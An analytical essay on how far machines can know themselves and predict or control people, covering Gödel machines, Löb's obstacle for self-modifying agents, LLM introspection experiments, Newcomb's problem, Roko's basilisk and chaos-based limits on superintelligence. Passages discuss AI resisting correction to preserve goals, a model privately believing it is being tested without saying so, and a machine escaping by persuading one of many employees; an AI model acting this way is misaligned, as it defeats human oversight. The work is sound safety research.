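In 2008 Omohundro added that these systems would want to understand themselves and clarify their goals. A machine that likes both chess and draughts can't choose between them consistently until it has settled how much each game matters. The machine therefore has a reason to seek self-knowledge, but it may not succeed.

### A program that contains its own text

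A complete description of a machine, stored inside the machine, seems to lead to a regress. The description is part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end. But consider this instruction:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys it writes out exactly the same line. The words in quotation marks do two jobs, because the reader copies them once as an instruction and once as a quotation. Nothing has to contain a smaller copy of itself. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine, and this one, in the language Python, uses the same trick:

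    s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)

In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can do far more with its own text than print it. Let Q be any program that takes the text of a program and some further input y. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program p that does with its own text whatever Q would do with it:

p(y) = Q(p, y) for every y.

The proof is short. If x is a program with two inputs, let S(x) be the program that runs x with x's own text as the first input, leaving only the second to fill in. Let v be the program that, given x and y, computes Q(S(x), y). Now let p be S(v). Then

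p(y) = v(v, y) = Q(S(v), y) = Q(p, y).

If Q counts how often a letter occurs in a text, for example, p counts how often it occurs in p.

A machine can have a complete description of its own program, but not of everything in its memory at every moment. A 10-bit memory has 1,024 possible states. If the machine sets aside 9 of those bits for a record of the whole memory, that record can take only 512 values, so some different states must share the same record.

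The program of a modern AI system consists mostly of numbers that its developers did not write. A trillion of these numbers, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes. A language model doesn't normally receive its own numbers as input, though it is logically possible. What the model could learn from reading them is a separate question.

### Predicting its own outputs

A machine that has its own code may still have to run it to find out what it will answer. Sometimes there is a shortcut, as when a chess program safely predicts that it will capture an undefended queen without working through its whole search. But there can't always be a shortcut, and Wolpert's proof shows that a device inside the world can't be guaranteed to infer its own conclusion.

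Inspecting itself can also change what the machine is trying to read. For example, a computer keeps a pointer to the instruction it is currently carrying out, and the pointer moves while the machine is reading it. The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber addressed this problem in *Gödel Machines* (2003), which describes his design for a self-rewriting system. The system first checks whether a piece of memory would change during the reading, and skips any that would. Even a successful reading takes time, so in his example a reading that starts at step 7,770,000 gives a fact about step 7,775,555. The machine can deduce some of the values it can't observe by analysing its code, but not all of them.

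*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, then trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did, so it seems to have had some information that its behaviour alone didn't reveal. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) mentions a related result, that models need fewer examples to learn to explain themselves than to learn to explain other models.

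This kind of advantage, which philosophers call privileged access, lets you know that you are hungry without observing your own behaviour. But some apparent cases of it disappear under testing. Models can correctly report their sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are, but *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that another model can infer it equally well from the same text. Models' judgements about grammar also match their own internal probabilities no better than they match those of other models. The review calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed, which seems right.

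### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's design is the most exact version of the idea that a machine could use its knowledge of itself to improve itself safely. A Gödel machine starts with a program that deals with the world in some ordinary way, such as by steering a robot, and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, whatever its builders know about the environment, and a utility function u that measures future success. The searcher goes through possible new programs and possible proofs until it finds a proof that

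u(switch to the new program now) > u(don't switch now).

The machine then switches, and the new program may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

The machine's option not to switch now includes continuing to search, so it doesn't just take the first improvement it finds. Similarly, a woman selling her house might accept an offer only after proving that it beats what she can expect from waiting. Schmidhuber therefore calls every such rewrite globally optimal, as long as the axioms are consistent. But consistent axioms can still be false, and if they misdescribe the environment, the machine can prove that a disastrous change will be useful.

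The machine also has to ignore any improvement it can't prove. Schmidhuber doesn't consider this a problem, because if no proof exists, then "humans cannot do much either". This is the weakest part of his case, since engineers often adopt improvements without proof, for example by building a new engine and measuring how much fuel it uses. A Gödel machine can use test results because its axioms include probability theory, but it must still prove from them that switching is worthwhile.

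He has a better answer to the objection that Rice's theorem leaves only trivial improvements to prove. Rice's theorem concerns methods that work for all programs, whereas a Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. It also doesn't have to calculate its exact future success, and might easily prove that making one subroutine twice as fast is worth the few moments the change would take.

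### Löb's theorem and successors

Suppose an AI takes an action only after proving, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a faster successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. The AI knows that the successor will do only what it has proved safe. To approve the successor, the AI must infer "this action is safe" from "T proves that this action is safe", and it must do so within T.

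In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed how rarely that step is available. Write □P for "T proves P", and suppose that T includes basic arithmetic and that a program could list its axioms. Löb's theorem is:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

In other words, T can prove "if T can prove P, then P is true" only when it can prove P. If P is the false statement 0 = 1, this gives Gödel's result that a consistent T can't prove its own consistency.

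The proof uses a sentence L that amounts to "If T proves this sentence, then P is true." L refers to its own text using much the same technique as a program that prints its own code.

1. Suppose T proves L. T can verify its own proofs, so it also proves □L. Putting the two together, it proves P.
2. The reasoning in step 1 is simple enough to carry out inside T, so T proves □L → □P.
3. By assumption T proves □P → P, so it proves □L → P.
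4. That is exactly what L states, so T proves L. By step 1, T proves P.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applies Löb's theorem to an AI that builds a successor, where both reason in the same formal system, T. The AI would need to prove, for every action the successor might take, that if T proves the action safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can do that only for actions it can already prove safe. The AI is like a manager who must approve every decision a deputy would ever make before hiring one, and so has little reason to hire. The paper calls this the Löbian obstacle. A Gödel machine seems to face it too, whenever the value of a rewrite depends on further rewrites that the new program will prove useful.

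The successor may be safe, and an outsider with stronger axioms might be able to prove it. This suggests getting around the obstacle by giving the builder stronger axioms than its successor. If T₁ is T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true, an AI that reasons in T₁ can approve a successor that reasons in T. But the axioms get weaker with each successor, so an AI that starts a hundred levels above T can approve a chain of only a hundred successors, the last of which cannot approve another this way.

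Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline, but they considered the problem only partly solved. Removing the limit carelessly creates another problem, called the procrastination paradox. In this paradox, an AI must press a button at some point but may leave the job to any successor it trusts to do it. Each AI leaves it to the next for the same reason, so none of them ever presses the button.

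An AI could also accept probability instead of proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason probabilistically. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties from one generation to the next, but Demski and colleagues sketch some basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility.

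High confidence in each rewrite doesn't guarantee that the machine's goals will survive many rewrites, because small risks add up. If failures are independent, a 99% chance of the goals surviving a thousand rewrites requires a failure rate of at most about one in 100,000 per rewrite.

### Knowing its own values

Omohundro's best-known conclusion is that a self-improving machine will usually try to keep its goals, because it judges any proposed change by the goals it has at the time. A chess machine considering a rewrite that would make it prefer draughts can predict that it would then win fewer chess games, so it rejects the rewrite. The machine only has to notice that the rewrite would change its preference, which doesn't require knowing everything about itself.

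A machine that rewrites itself can keep its goal most easily if its utility function is a separate piece of code, which it can copy word for word into its successor. Even then, the copied code may not have the same effect. For example, the goal might be to maximize "games won", with another part of the program recognizing wins by reading a scoreboard. If a rewrite changes how the program reads scoreboards, the machine could start pursuing something else even though the line about games won is unchanged.

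Training adjusts the same enormous collection of numbers for everything from grammar to manners, so a language model has no separate file of values to copy. If you ask a model what it values, a true answer wouldn't show that it had examined itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the usual design for such systems, but may do so only because it was trained to. A model could call itself honest for the same reason.

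Even a machine that knew its goals exactly wouldn't always preserve them. A blackmailer might threaten to burn down a paperclip machine's factory unless it hands over half its output. If the machine could visibly rewrite itself to rank giving in as worse than losing the factory, the blackmailer would have nothing to gain by making the threat. The machine would then serve its current goal best by changing it. Omohundro's conclusion is therefore a tendency with exceptions.

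### What models notice inside themselves

Jack Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested whether models can notice a concept planted in their internal activity. For example, he recorded a model's activity when it was asked to talk about bread and subtracted its average activity for other words, which left a pattern that roughly represented bread. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought into it, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word and then identified the thought correctly.

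Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded about 20% of the time with 50 concepts and the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect one. The patterns didn't produce more yeses to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply making the model say yes. Some of the failures were odd. After an injection of "ocean", one answer was that there was no injected thought and that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

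Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that tampering with a model's earlier activity can give it a false view of itself. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked about it. The model normally dismissed the word as an accident. If he also planted a pattern representing "bread" in its activity from before that reply, it accepted the word as intentional. The model was apparently consulting its earlier activity to judge whether it had meant to say the word.

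Other researchers have found similar abilities in models that anyone can download. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that Qwen and Llama models often detect that a concept has been injected but name the wrong one, frequently apples. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted concepts in the earlier part of a conversation with a Qwen model. When they first showed the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its answers then carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts they had planted, compared with about 3.2 bits for perfect identification if the nine were equally common.

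So information can be inside a model without reaching its answers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) explains part of the reason. In Google's Gemma 3, some internal features promote the answer "no" by default, and the model detects an injection only if it sets off other features that suppress them. Removing the model's learned tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, though false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The model learned to tell injections from ordinary trials in the training that followed its initial text-prediction stage. Before that later training, it claimed to detect something about 40% of the time, with or without an injection.

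The most serious doubt about these experiments is whether a model that detects an injection is observing itself at all. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which the researchers left the model's activity unchanged and the prompt told it to be obsessed with some concept. Models that had passed Lindsey's test often reported an injected thought in these trials too. They still couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart when the researchers offered "someone manipulated the text" as a possible answer. A model can therefore respond reliably to an injection without knowing that its own activity has been changed.

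Singh and colleagues think training could probably teach a model to tell the two cases apart, and they don't conclude that models can't introspect. They also set a high standard, requiring a representation that is about the model's own state and not just a mechanism that reacts to it. A model could give useful warnings that something was wrong whether or not it met that standard.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a striking case of a model failing to report an internal state. Experimenters injected a pattern associated with pain into the model. The pattern changed the model's behaviour, the experimenters could still detect it where the answer was forming, and the model could be trained to name it without error. Yet when they asked in the ordinary way, the model reported pain no more often than in matched control trials, with one exception, where the difference was 2.2 percentage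 points.

All of these tests plant one pattern at a time, chosen from a handful. Even a model that scored 100% would show only that it knew one fact about itself, while billions of numbers were changing inside it. But the large gains from a different prompt or a little training suggest that models could score well above the present rates.

### Reading a model from outside

A machine could study itself the way human researchers study models, without relying on introspection. It would have its complete code and every intermediate number, and it could repeat a run as often as needed. Researchers have had this kind of access to their own models for years, so their progress is a fair test of how much can be learned from a full copy of the code.

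Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain completely how its models work, but this had proven difficult. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team had largely turned to work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar turn away from "ambitious reverse-engineering", as Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

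Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He thinks they can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In one image model with an improved design, he found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and it may be right. Knowing what each neuron responds to would still leave a lot to explain, including how the model will behave in a given case.

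Partial knowledge can still be valuable. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one module to describe a model's internal activity in words and another to rebuild the activity from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more the description must have captured. They found cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed that someone was testing it but didn't say so. A machine could use a similar tool on itself to learn about its own thoughts, much as an outsider does.

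### Which arguments need complete self-knowledge

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion needs a machine to know itself only well enough to improve its design. The machine can try a thousand changes, test each one and keep those that help. If only one in a hundred helps, it still ends up with about ten improvements. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. AI developers have also made their models far more capable without fully understanding how any of them works, and a machine that took over the job could start with the same partial knowledge.

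The claim that a superintelligence is certain to keep its original goals however often it rewrites itself requires much more self-knowledge. The machine would have to know exactly what its goals are, foresee how each change would affect them, and be sure that its successors would take the same care. Löb's theorem blocks the obvious proof that they would, and the probabilistic methods give confidence but not certainty. A writer whose argument needs the guarantee is therefore assuming self-knowledge that no one has shown a machine could have.

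Most warnings about AI don't depend on a machine being able to guarantee that its goals will never change. They depend on a machine that tries to protect its goals and often succeeds, so that it resists people who want to correct it. People would be no safer if its goals drifted anyway, say from making paperclips to making staples. The guarantee matters more to someone who hopes to give the first self-improving machine good goals and rely on it to pass them on forever. That hope is harder to sustain if the machine improves itself by trial and error, because a test can show that a rewritten version plays better chess without showing that it has kept the same goals.

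## Conclusions about prediction and defeat

A machine that understood only part of itself could still know a great deal about people. Many frightening conclusions about superintelligence depend on such knowledge: that it would foresee every choice you make, punish you for what you did before it existed, control anyone it wanted to, and defeat humanity whatever humanity did. Most of these conclusions also have a weaker form, and evidence for the weaker form usually doesn't support the stronger one.

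### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the best-known puzzle about a being that predicts people, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You face two boxes. You can see $1,000 in one of them. The other is closed and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the closed box alone or take both. The predictor has already put the million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that one, or left it empty if it expected you to take both. It has almost always been right about other people.

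On LessWrong the predictor is usually a superintelligence called Omega, which makes the puzzle sound as if it needs a nearly omniscient mind. The arithmetic shows that it doesn't. Evidential decision theorists recommend whichever action would be the best news about how things will turn out. Let p be the predictor's accuracy, and suppose it is the same for people who take one box and people who take both. The average payoffs are

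one box: p × $1,000,000
both boxes: (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

In Newcomb's problem, taking one box has the higher average payoff once the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, which is barely better than chance. At 90%, the averages are $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. The accuracy required is less than relative advantage, because you might still predict your own choices far better than the predictor does. Anyone who accepts this reasoning should therefore take one box even when the predictor is an observant friend.

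The threshold is ½ + s/(2L), where s is the amount in the open box and L is the prize that may be in the closed one. If s were $900,000 and L were $1 million, the predictor would have to be right 95% of the time. It would need to be perfect only if the two prizes were equal.

Overall accuracy can also mislead. Suppose 70% of players take only the closed box and the predictor fills it for everybody. The predictor is right 70% of the time, but the box is full whatever you do, so you should take both. Whether to take one box or both depends on how much more often the closed box is full for people who take it alone than for people who take both. With the original prizes, a difference of more than a tenth of a percentage point is enough to favor taking only the closed box.

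Causal decision theorists take both boxes anyway, because they recommend the action that causes the best results, and nothing you do now can change what is in the closed box. Whatever it contains, taking both gets you $1,000 more. Most of them give the same advice even if the predictor is perfect, though they admit that people who take only the closed box tend to end up with more money. So the two camps disagree about what makes a choice rational, and a more accurate predictor wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

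None of this shows that a machine could predict every choice you will ever make, since Newcomb's problem assumes an accurate predictor. To be right every time, a predictor would need something like the knowledge of Laplace's intellect, at least about your brain and everything that might affect it. Even that might not be enough if you let a Geiger counter decide, because on the usual reading of quantum physics nothing beforehand determines when it will click. Nozick dealt with this case by having his predictor leave the box empty for anyone it expects to choose at random. If you are also a predictor, Wolpert's theorem implies that you and the machine can't both be guaranteed to be right about each other.

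### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted a thought experiment about a superintelligence that wants to do as much good as possible. People it could have saved die every day until someone builds it, so it would prefer that people had worked harder on building it. It might therefore adopt a policy of punishing everyone who knew it was possible and didn't do all they could to help. If they had died, it could punish simulated copies of them. People who foresaw the policy would have a reason to help. People who had never heard of it couldn't respond to the threat, so punishing them would be pointless. By this argument, reading the post put people in danger.

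Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject from the forum for years, which helped make it famous. He later said he had never thought the argument was correct, but had objected to someone publishing an idea that would harm its readers if it worked. The name "Roko's basilisk" comes from the legendary reptile that kills with a look.

The machine would have to find out who had heard of the argument and what each of them did about it. It could learn a good deal from forum posts, bank records and old messages, although someone who read the post and never mentioned it might escape notice. It would also need to make copies of the dead. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) considers a similar threat, in which a machine claims to be simulating many copies of you in exactly your situation, so that you might be one of them, and says it will torture them unless you obey. The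 paper's reply is that chaos in the brain could make good enough copies impossible. That may be so, but a rough copy wouldn't necessarily know it was rough, so this doesn't completely remove the threat.

The basilisk argument fails even if the machine knows everything about everyone. By the time the machine exists, people have already helped or not, and punishing them uses computing power without changing that. A defender can answer with Newcomb's problem. The player can't change what is in the box either, yet players with a policy of taking one box get the million because the predictor foresees their choice. Similarly, a machine with a policy of punishing might have received more help from people who foresaw that policy.

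But in this comparison the machine is the player, and the people of 2010 are the predictor. They would have to be able to tell a machine that would punish them from one that wouldn't, long before anyone had built either. If B is the value to the machine of getting help and C is the cost of punishing, then the policy gains it

[P(help | it would punish) − P(help | it would not)] × B − C.

Some people might be frightened into helping the machine. But they can't tell what it will really do, so they are equally likely to be frightened whether or not it adopts the policy. The policy therefore brings the machine no extra help and leaves it worse off. Giving the machine more knowledge doesn't change this, because the problem is that people don't know enough about the machine. AI Impacts makes a similar point about acausal trade, in which two parties who can't communicate each keep a bargain because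 they predict that the other will. Each has to predict the other well enough to know that it will follow through.

People who never give in to threats also have some protection, for the same reason as the paperclip machine that rewrites itself to defy a blackmailer. Roko's machine is also only one of those people might imagine, and another might punish everyone who helped build it, perhaps because they rushed a dangerous project.

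Beth Singler connects the episode with religion in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2017). The title refers to Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that you should bet on God because you would give up only finite pleasures if you were wrong and gain infinite happiness if you were right. Even a tiny chance of an infinite gain outweighs any finite loss. The basilisk replaces the infinite gain with an enormous loss and the life of faith with a donation to AI research. Singler examines how the thought experiment draws on older religious arguments of this sort. She treats the forum's expectations of a superintelligence with aims of its own as an example of implicit religion, a scholarly term for secular commitments that work much like religious ones. She finds the case striking because the community openly derided religion and hoped to perfect human rationality.

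Her comparison helps explain why an old objection to the wager also works against the basilisk. Denis Diderot remarked in the eighteenth century that an imam could reason just as Pascal did. Similarly, a believer in some other machine could reason just as Roko did. The basilisk argument is weaker than Pascal's because Roko's machine punishes people only to influence them before it exists, whereas Pascal's God has his own reasons for rewarding believers.

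In 2007, Yudkowsky described a problem related to the wager and called it Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and threatens to do something unimaginably terrible if you refuse. If you multiply the size of the harm by the small probability that he means it, you may decide to hand over the wallet. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the calculation, even if they can't say what.

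### Heninger and Johnson's argument from chaos

One way to picture a superintelligence that can make anybody do anything is to imagine a machine with an accurate simulation of a person. The machine could try millions of sentences on the simulation and then say whichever one worked. Heninger and Johnson argue in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that chaos limits such abilities.

In an example from Heninger (2023), *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a round bumper. An error the size of an atom grows to the size of a bumper after 12 bounces, because 5^12 is about 240 million. A player who knew the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre would lose track of it between the third and fourth bounces. A machine that measured the position a million times more precisely could predict only eight or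 nine more bounces.

The general rule, which Ganguly states with one more constant, is

T = (1/λ) × ln(δ/ε),

where T is how far ahead you can predict, ε is the error in your measurement, δ is the largest error you can put up with, and λ measures how fast errors grow. The logarithm is why better instruments extend weather forecasts so slowly.

Parts of the brain seem to behave chaotically. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) describes how cells in the retina respond to a flashing light. Below nine flashes a second, the cells respond to every flash in the same way. As the flashes speed up, the response repeats only every second flash and then every fourth, and above fifteen a second it becomes chaotic. During an epileptic seizure, uncertainty about the brain's electrical activity doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At half a second per doubling, an error grows about a thousandfold in five seconds.

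But seizures aren't typical, and researchers disagree about whether the ordinary activity of a whole brain is chaotic or only noisy. AI Impacts concedes that people can predict some human behaviour long in advance. If your uncle has taken two sugars in his tea for thirty years, you can predict how he'll take it tomorrow without scanning his neurons. The argument from chaos applies to decisions that depend on small disturbances in the brain, and nobody knows what proportion of decisions do.

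### How far ahead machines can forecast the weather

Weather forecasting gives a better idea of how firm such limits are, because forecasters check their predictions against what happens. In *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast* (Paul, 2026), the climatologist Judah Cohen describes the traditional view, which comes from Edward Lorenz, one of the founders of chaos theory, that noise overwhelms the forecaster's initial signal after about two weeks.

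The research behind Paul's headline is impressive but much more modest than the headline. Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, trained a program to correct the systematic errors of existing forecasts three and four weeks ahead. On a score where 0 means no better than historical averages and 1 means perfect, a leading AI system averaged 0.03, and their correction doubled that. One hybrid system reached about 0.2 for temperature. These forecasts cover the average over a whole week, so you can't use them to decide whether to hold a wedding outdoors, but they are still useful. In a real-time competition in the autumn of 2025, the group's entry took first place for every variable, ahead of 34 other teams and six national and international forecasting centres. Without such corrections, AI models don't always lead at this range. *Evaluation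 of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction* (2026) found them slightly ahead of a physics-based system in the first week, but the average of that system's many forecasts was still best in weeks three and four.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, adjusted the starting conditions of an AI weather model called GraphCast until its forecasts matched the actual weather in 2020. Changes about the size of ordinary measurement errors cut the error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. Nobody can forecast this way yet, because finding the right changes required knowing the later weather. Some of the improvement also came from compensating for GraphCast's own mistakes. At four days, the new starting conditions reduced GraphCast's error by 62% but another model's by only 21%. Still, the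 result gives some reason to doubt that two weeks is a fundamental limit on weather forecasting.

AI weather models have already passed one supposed limit. By one estimate, learning to forecast from past weather alone would take 10^30 years of records, but today's models manage with about 40. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, think the models succeed partly because their training data leave out small, fast motions in the air. Errors spread through those motions, but a model can learn the motions' average effect without following each one. The version of the Pangu-Weather model that moves ahead 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the hourly version gives them for 2.0 days. Part of the difference may arise because the hourly version takes 24 times as many steps, with a chance of error at each. But in a simplified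 mathematical model of the atmosphere, networks trained on every detail also predicted the large-scale motions about seven times worse than networks trained on coarse data.

The drawback is that the models don't reproduce the butterfly effect, the very rapid growth of tiny errors. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, found that newer models, which produce a range of possible forecasts, also have trouble reproducing it. So a forecaster can improve by ignoring most of what is happening. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a better mind is always closer to Laplace's intellect. Small improvements can also matter in practice. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the company's forecasts can give an extra day of warning. A navy with that extra day could get its ships out of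 harbour while its enemy's were still tied up.

### Steering without predicting

Critics of Heninger and Johnson point out that an intelligent agent can act on a system as well as predict it. Commenters on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* note that a good pinball player keeps the ball where she can control it, away from the most chaotic parts of the table. A reply beneath *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* argues more generally that if slight pushes can change where a chaotic system goes, someone who keeps watching it can use them to steer it away from bad outcomes, even with imperfect measurements. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which swings chaotically but can be held upright by a fast enough vibration.

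Steering makes long plans much more likely to succeed. AI Impacts ridicules stories in which a machine says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet, starting a chain of events that ends with the machine possessing deadly factories. If such a plan has 20 steps, each with a very generous 95% chance of working, the whole plan has a 36% chance. But if the machine can see when a step has failed and retry it once, with the same chance of success, each step works 99.75% of the time and the whole plan 95% of the time. The story is ridiculous because the machine speaks once and then has to rely on its forecast.

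Steering a brain is harder than steering a pinball. AI Impacts argues that completely controlling a brain would take corrections more than once a second, some of them microscopic and inside the brain. One commenter finds it mildly reassuring that a system that has to keep intervening might lose control of someone who goes on a nature retreat. Another points out that people can make themselves hard to steer by basing decisions on a good source of randomness.

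Controlling people rarely requires controlling their brains. A locked cell holds a prisoner whatever she is thinking. A manipulator also rarely needs to persuade one particular person. Suppose a machine has a 1% chance of talking any given employee into letting it out, and 500 employees talk to it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one gives in is 1 − 0.99^500, or over 99%, although the machine can't predict which one it will be. Human fraudsters work in much the same way, approaching many people without knowing who will be fooled.

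Chaos and randomness therefore give us strong reason to doubt that a superintelligence could control any chosen person with certainty, but little reason to doubt that it would often get its way. AI Impacts suggests checking how well the most skilled human brainwashers have done, which would be a sensible start but wouldn't settle how much better a machine could do.

### Chess and the defeat of humanity

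In May 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in a six-game match. It lost the first game, won two and drew three. To win, it only had to play better than Kasparov. It was far from solving chess, which would have required knowing the result of perfect play from the opening position. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At that speed, looking once at each of the roughly 10^44 possible positions would have taken more than 10^28 years.

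Draughts shows that a program can become champion long before the game is solved. The program Chinook took the man-machine world title in 1994, after the human champion withdrew because of illness. Its makers finished solving the game only in 2007, and found that it is a draw if both sides play perfectly, so even an omniscient player can't beat a perfect defence.

The claim that a superintelligence could defeat humanity is like the claim that Deep Blue could defeat Kasparov. It requires relative advantage, and no theorem about omniscience touches it. How likely the machine would be to win depends partly on the size of the advantage. In the rating system that chess players use, someone d points above her opponent should average

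1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points a game, counting a draw as half. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. A large enough advantage makes the result very probable without any knowledge of what the opponent will do.

In chess, both players start with the same pieces, and the comparison with AI leaves this out. A grandmaster who starts without her queen can lose to a good amateur. A new AI might depend on its opponents for electricity, chips and repairs, and would have to find substitutes before it could do without them. It might manage this by earning money or persuading people to help, but anyone who argues from chess needs to explain how.

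How much room there is above human ability also matters. AI Impacts compares noughts and crosses, which leaves no room, with chess, which left plenty, and pinball, where planning more than a few bounces ahead is impossible for anyone. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that running a country or a company is more like pinball, because intelligence helps less over longer periods. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, judges and economists scored higher on cognitive tests than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

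The Swedish figures are weak evidence for this. Voters and company boards also choose people for charm and ambition, so leaders might score lower even if intelligence helped them a great deal. AI Impacts makes a similar criticism and thinks the conclusion is probably wrong, even though it also sets out the argument from chaos. Many things that people do badly aren't inherently unpredictable.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that if the world is too chaotic for a superintelligence to plan in, it should also be too chaotic for people, yet people build bridges and win wars. The argument from chaos would work only if people had already found nearly all the regularities worth finding, which seems unlikely because scientists keep finding more. The commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* who imagined ten trillion AI workers also thinks it is possible to be far more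 capable than humans.

"It would win against every possible defence" is a much bigger claim than that it would beat the defences people will actually think of. Those are a small part of all possible defences, and a machine could beat every one of them but be helpless against one that nobody tries. To be sure of beating them all, it would need a complete solution to the contest, which requires something like logical omniscience as well as knowledge of what everyone has. Even a complete solution wouldn't be enough if, as in draughts, the other side had a defence that holds. At least one such defence exists at the moment, because people could decide not to build the machine, as Yudkowsky and Soares want, and that would work however much the machine would have known.

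| Conclusion | Knowledge it needs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| You should take one box because the machine predicts you | Slightly better than chance | Follows on evidential decision theory; causal theorists reject it at any accuracy |
| It will predict every choice you make | The exact physical state of you and your surroundings | Out of reach |
| It will punish people who didn't help to build it | Good records of what people did | Fails even if the machine knows everything |
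| It will often get people to do what it wants | Relative advantage | Plausible |
| It can control any chosen person with certainty | The exact state of a brain, plus constant corrections | Out of reach, except by physical force |
| It could defeat humanity | Relative advantage, plus enough resources | Possible, and no limit on knowledge rules it out |
| It would win against every possible defence | A complete solution to the contest | Unsupported, and perhaps false even of an omniscient machine |

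## Conclusions about trust and rule

Some people look forward to a superintelligence because they expect it to know better than we do. They hope it could tell us what is good for us and run an economy without mistakes, and some think we should then obey it. These hopes also have weaker and stronger forms.

### Knowing what is good for us

In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth defined moral rightness using an imaginary judge, the ideal observer. He proposed that calling an act right means roughly that any ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine what the act would be like for everyone it affects. It has no personal stake, favours no one, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth left out moral facts because the definition would otherwise be circular, since an act would be right if someone who already knew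 it was right approved of it. Requiring the observer to know only the relevant facts wouldn't avoid the circularity, because deciding which facts are morally relevant is itself a moral question.

Firth uses an ideal observer's omniscience to define the right answer, and his definition works even if no such observer exists. Similarly, "the shortest route through these fifty towns" picks out a route even though nobody could compare all 3 × 10^62 possibilities. Limits on what a machine can know therefore do little to weaken his definition, but they do refute the expectation that a machine will find the right answer by becoming the ideal observer.

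The philosopher Richard Brandt raised a separate problem with the definition in 1955. Two observers could know all the same facts and still react differently, perhaps because they grew up with different feelings about loyalty or revenge. If so, there would be no single answer for a machine to find.

Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004) proposes that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act on those wishes where they agree. In one of his examples, Fred asks for box A because he thinks there is a diamond in it, but the diamond is in box B. A helper needs to know very little to understand this and give him box B. Working out what billions of people would want after years of imagined learning and argument takes vastly more knowledge, and small mistakes early on could change the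 result.

Yudkowsky didn't expect the machine to get this exactly right. He wanted it to track its own uncertainty and to require more agreement to act than to hold back. An omniscient machine wouldn't need these precautions. He later advised against giving this goal to the first advanced AI because it is too hard.

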